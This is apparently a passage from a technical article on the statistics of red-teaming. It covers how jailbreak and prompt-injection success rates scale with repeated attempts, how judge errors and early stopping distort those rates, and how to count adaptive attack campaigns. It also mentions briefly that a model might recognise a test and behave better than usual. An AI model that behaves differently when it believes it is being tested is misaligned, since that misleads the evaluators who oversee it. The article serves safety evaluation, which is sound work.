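Feng, Liu and colleagues tested the formula on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Applying $1-(1-p)^n$ to each request's observed success rate gave an average error of 12.0 points. This simpler method predicts no successes for any request that had none in 100 attempts, so it underestimates how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

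The ranking of attacks can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the 15th.

The beta distribution doesn't always fit. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many never succeeded in 100, so the statistical model had to include a group of requests with no chance of success. This changes the forecast for large budgets, because the beta formula eventually reaches 100%, while a group that never succeeds keeps the forecast below that. However, 100 attempts can't distinguish a chance of zero from a chance of 1 in 10,000.

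Published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest such a ceiling. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. If attacks could never succeed against 37% of the targets, and each attempt against the rest had a 7.5% chance, the three rates would be 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0%. Three figures are too few to confirm this explanation, but an evaluator could test it by allowing more than 100 attempts, which would gain the attacker almost nothing if the explanation is right.

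Evaluators also need to state what counts as success over repeated attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) compares two rules. The first counts a request as broken if at least one attempt succeeds, and the second only if every attempt does. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of working, the success rate over ten attempts is 99.9% under the first rule and 0.1% under the second. The first figure matters to an attacker who needs only one harmful response, while the second measures how reliable the attack is.

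### Stopping at the first success

Red teamers often stop once an attack works. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and the red teamer reports one divided by the number of attempts. They report 100% if the first attempt works, 50% if the second does, and so on. The average report is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n}(0.1)(0.9)^{n-1} = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\ln 10 \approx 26\%.$$

That is more than twice the true rate, because lucky early successes count for so much.

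Dividing total successes by total attempts doesn't fix the problem if requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half the requests are easy, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 1% chance, so the average rate is 25.5%. If the red teamer keeps trying each request until it works, easy requests take two attempts on average and hard ones take 100. The pooled rate is then about one success per 51 attempts, or 2%. Stopping at the first success exaggerated the rate in the first example, but here it greatly understates it because nearly all the attempts go to the hard requests.

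The simplest solution is to fix the number of attempts for each request and continue after a success. If attempts are independent repeats and $c$ of $n$ succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in a smaller number $m$ is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{m}\bigg/\binom{n}{m}.$$

With 5 successes in 100 attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 42%. Feng, Liu and colleagues note that researchers already use the formula behind this estimate to evaluate code generation. The formula doesn't apply when an attacker learns from each response, because the order of the attempts then matters.

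In the hijacking competition, participants could see each response before submitting the attack for judging, and could switch between models and scenarios. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submitted attacks. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, yet participants hijacked it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in deployment, since effort was uneven and participants could see more of the agent's context than real attackers usually can. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the rates, because most models faced a similar number of participants.

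### When attacks change the judge's errors

A control variate correction measured on ordinary prompts can fail under attack. For the example judge at a true harm rate of 10%, the correction is 0.4 points. The next table applies it to two invented attacks, one that disguises harmful text and one that produces alarming but useless text.

| | True harm rate | Harmful responses caught | Safe responses flagged | Judge's rate | After the old correction |
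|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 10% | 95% | 1% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| Disguised harm | 30% | 60% | 5% | 21.5% | 21.1% |
| Alarming but useless text | 5% | 95% | 20% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The corrected estimates rank the two attacks in the wrong order, and the stated standard error wouldn't reveal the problem.

Real judges make different errors under attack. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that an initial judge had flagged as harmful, drawn from five kinds of attack on four models. They found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the type of request. Because the sample contained only responses that the first judge had flagged, it was harder to judge than a random sample of attack responses would be. It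 also provides no measure of the harm that the first judge missed.

More attempts per request produce more false alarms. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses at random. After 100 attempts per request, the judge will have flagged at least one response, and so reported a success, for about 63% of the requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. It also multiplies the reported success rate by the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful, which corrects for false alarms but not for harmful responses the judge missed.

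The evaluator can correct for both kinds of error by having people label a random sample of responses from the attacks themselves. This makes the control variate estimate unbiased again, however inaccurate the attack has made the judge. The evaluator needs new labels for each new attack, which is expensive, but labels from ordinary traffic cannot replace them.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

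Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and the measurements must be valid. To meet the first condition, an evaluator should state what counts as success, what distribution of goals the attacker might have, and what resources and information they have.

They show that a well-known comparison failed the first condition. A study reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for an older one, on the same model. For its own attack, the study generated 392 responses per request and judged the one that a scoring model rated most harmful. For the older attack, it judged a single response per request. A request with a 1% chance of getting a harmful response each time has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 responses.

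Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 of the requests, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature. 83% of the requests produced at least one response that the judge classified as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model. The judges weren't identical, so the five-point gap means little, but much of that method's apparent success may have come from the number of attempts.

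The measurements can fail the second condition in several ways. Ten of those 160 supposedly harmful requests are in the political activities category, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of the ten would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Judge errors also distort comparisons when they differ between models. Suppose two models both give harmful responses to half of the attacks, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. If the judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful responses and 16% of its safe ones, the measured rate is 46%. If it flags 90% of the second model's harmful responses and 30% of its safe ones, the measured rate is 60%, so the models appear to differ by 14 points although they are equally safe.

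### Counting campaigns

When each attempt depends on the last response, the attempts aren't separate trials. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each informed by the previous reply, has run a single trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over.

If 20 independent campaigns of 100 attempts each all fail, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the chance that a campaign succeeds is 14%. An evaluator who treated the 2,000 attempts as independent would report a limit of 0.15% per attempt.

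The competition's published intervals treat attempts as independent. For agents that use tools, the success rate was 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow implies about 90,000 independent attempts. If all 464 participants had contributed equally, each would have made about 194 attempts, and a correlation of only 0.01 between attempts by the same person would widen the interval by 70%. The real effect is probably larger, because a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. Some groups of attacks each came entirely from one person, and the four most widely applicable of these came from four different people.

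In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four AI models each attack the same deliberately vulnerable computer 100 times, treating each whole campaign as one trial. The models fully succeeded in 25, 56, 61 and 85 runs. A service outage cut short 39 of Claude Sonnet 4's runs, and an early draft wrongly counted these errors as refusals. Claude succeeded in the other 61, so its success rate is 61% if the interrupted runs count as failures and 100% if they are excluded. The second figure may be too high, because slow or difficult runs are more exposed to an outage. Evaluators should therefore record why each campaign ended.

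Kaur also argues that a campaign's value as evidence depends on how much more often it succeeds against an unsafe model than against an acceptably safe one, so a high success rate alone doesn't make it informative. The next table uses Kaur's illustrative success rates.

| Success against an unsafe model | Success against a safe model | If the campaign fails, odds shift towards safe by | If it succeeds, odds shift towards unsafe by |
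|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 times | 9 times |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 times | 1.06 times |
| 90% | 90% | no change | no change |

One failed campaign of the first kind is as informative as about 4,400 harmless responses on a benchmark that distinguishes a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The evaluator finds the values in the first column by running the same campaign against a model already known to be unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. The second column is harder to find because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe enough. A failed campaign would also be less informative than the calculation suggests if the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

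### Sampling attackers by skill and budget

Stratified sampling still works if the evaluator samples campaigns. The strata can be levels of attacker skill, as long as the evaluator assigns each attacker to a level before seeing their results. Skill affects how widely an attack works as well as how often. In FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), random searches mostly found jailbreaks that worked in one of five areas of serious misuse, while searches guided by experts found many more that worked in three or more areas.

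Suppose an evaluator recruits 120 attackers, gives each a budget of 100 attempts, and records when they first succeed. These are invented results:

| Attacker skill | Campaigns | Success within 10 attempts | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 2 (5%) |
| Practised | 40 | 4 (10%) | 10 (25%) |
| Expert | 40 | 14 (35%) | 28 (70%) |

These attackers can stop when they succeed, because the evaluator reports the share of campaigns that succeed within each budget. The budget can also be set in time or money.

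Nobody knows the true mix of attackers, so the evaluator should report a range. If experts make up 1% to 10% of attackers and practised attackers 10% to 30%, the overall success rate within 100 attempts is between 7.7% and 17.5%. The estimate is linear in the weights, so its limits occur at the ends of those ranges. For a harm that only an expert could carry out, the relevant rate is the one in the expert row, which has a Wilson interval of 55% to 82%.

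The highest observed rate among the categories tends to be too high. If nine categories all have a true rate of 10% and the evaluator labels 100 responses in each, the highest observed rate will be about 14.5% on average. Retesting the apparent worst category with a fresh sample removes this bias. The worst category may also differ between models. In the competition, agents that use tools were the most vulnerable in most cases, but attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more often when it was operating a computer (1.1% of attempts) than when it was using tools (0.6%).

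These figures apply to one version of the system and its defences. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) argues that security evaluations must keep changing because attackers tailor their methods to particular targets and defences. After a defence changes, attackers need a chance to work on the new version, since replaying the old campaigns would test only whether the old methods still work.

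A newly published jailbreak can make the figures out of date even if the system stays the same. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates how such a release would change misusers' chances of success, but assumes they wouldn't try more often. That assumption seems optimistic because an easy method could attract people who had given up, so the evaluator could include a higher number of attempts in the range.

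### The case for reporting averages anyway

Most people who send a harmful request probably ask once or twice, perhaps reword the question, and give up. If so, an average over real traffic is a good estimate of how much harm users encounter, and a worst-case figure would greatly exaggerate it.

OpenAI's deployment simulation gives this argument some support. Conversations with an older model were a tolerable substitute for conversations with the new one, so people evidently didn't change their behaviour enough between versions to make the averages useless. But because the simulation keeps the user's earlier messages fixed, it can't show what an attacker would have tried next.

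How much adaptive attackers matter to the average also depends on how rare harm is in ordinary conversations. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are adaptive campaigns, and half of them succeed. The campaigns raise the average by only 0.04 percentage points if 10% of ordinary conversations are harmful, but they double it if only 0.05% are. For harms where a single success could be catastrophic, the average is the wrong measure even if campaigns barely change it.

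Developers can check the assumption in their own logs by drawing a random sample of users who received a refusal, following their later conversations, and counting how many kept trying and how many eventually succeeded. Sampling single responses would miss this, because a user's tenth attempt may look like any other request. The average is a fair summary of current use in a category if persistent users account for little of the harm. If they account for much of it, the developer should also report success by number of attempts.
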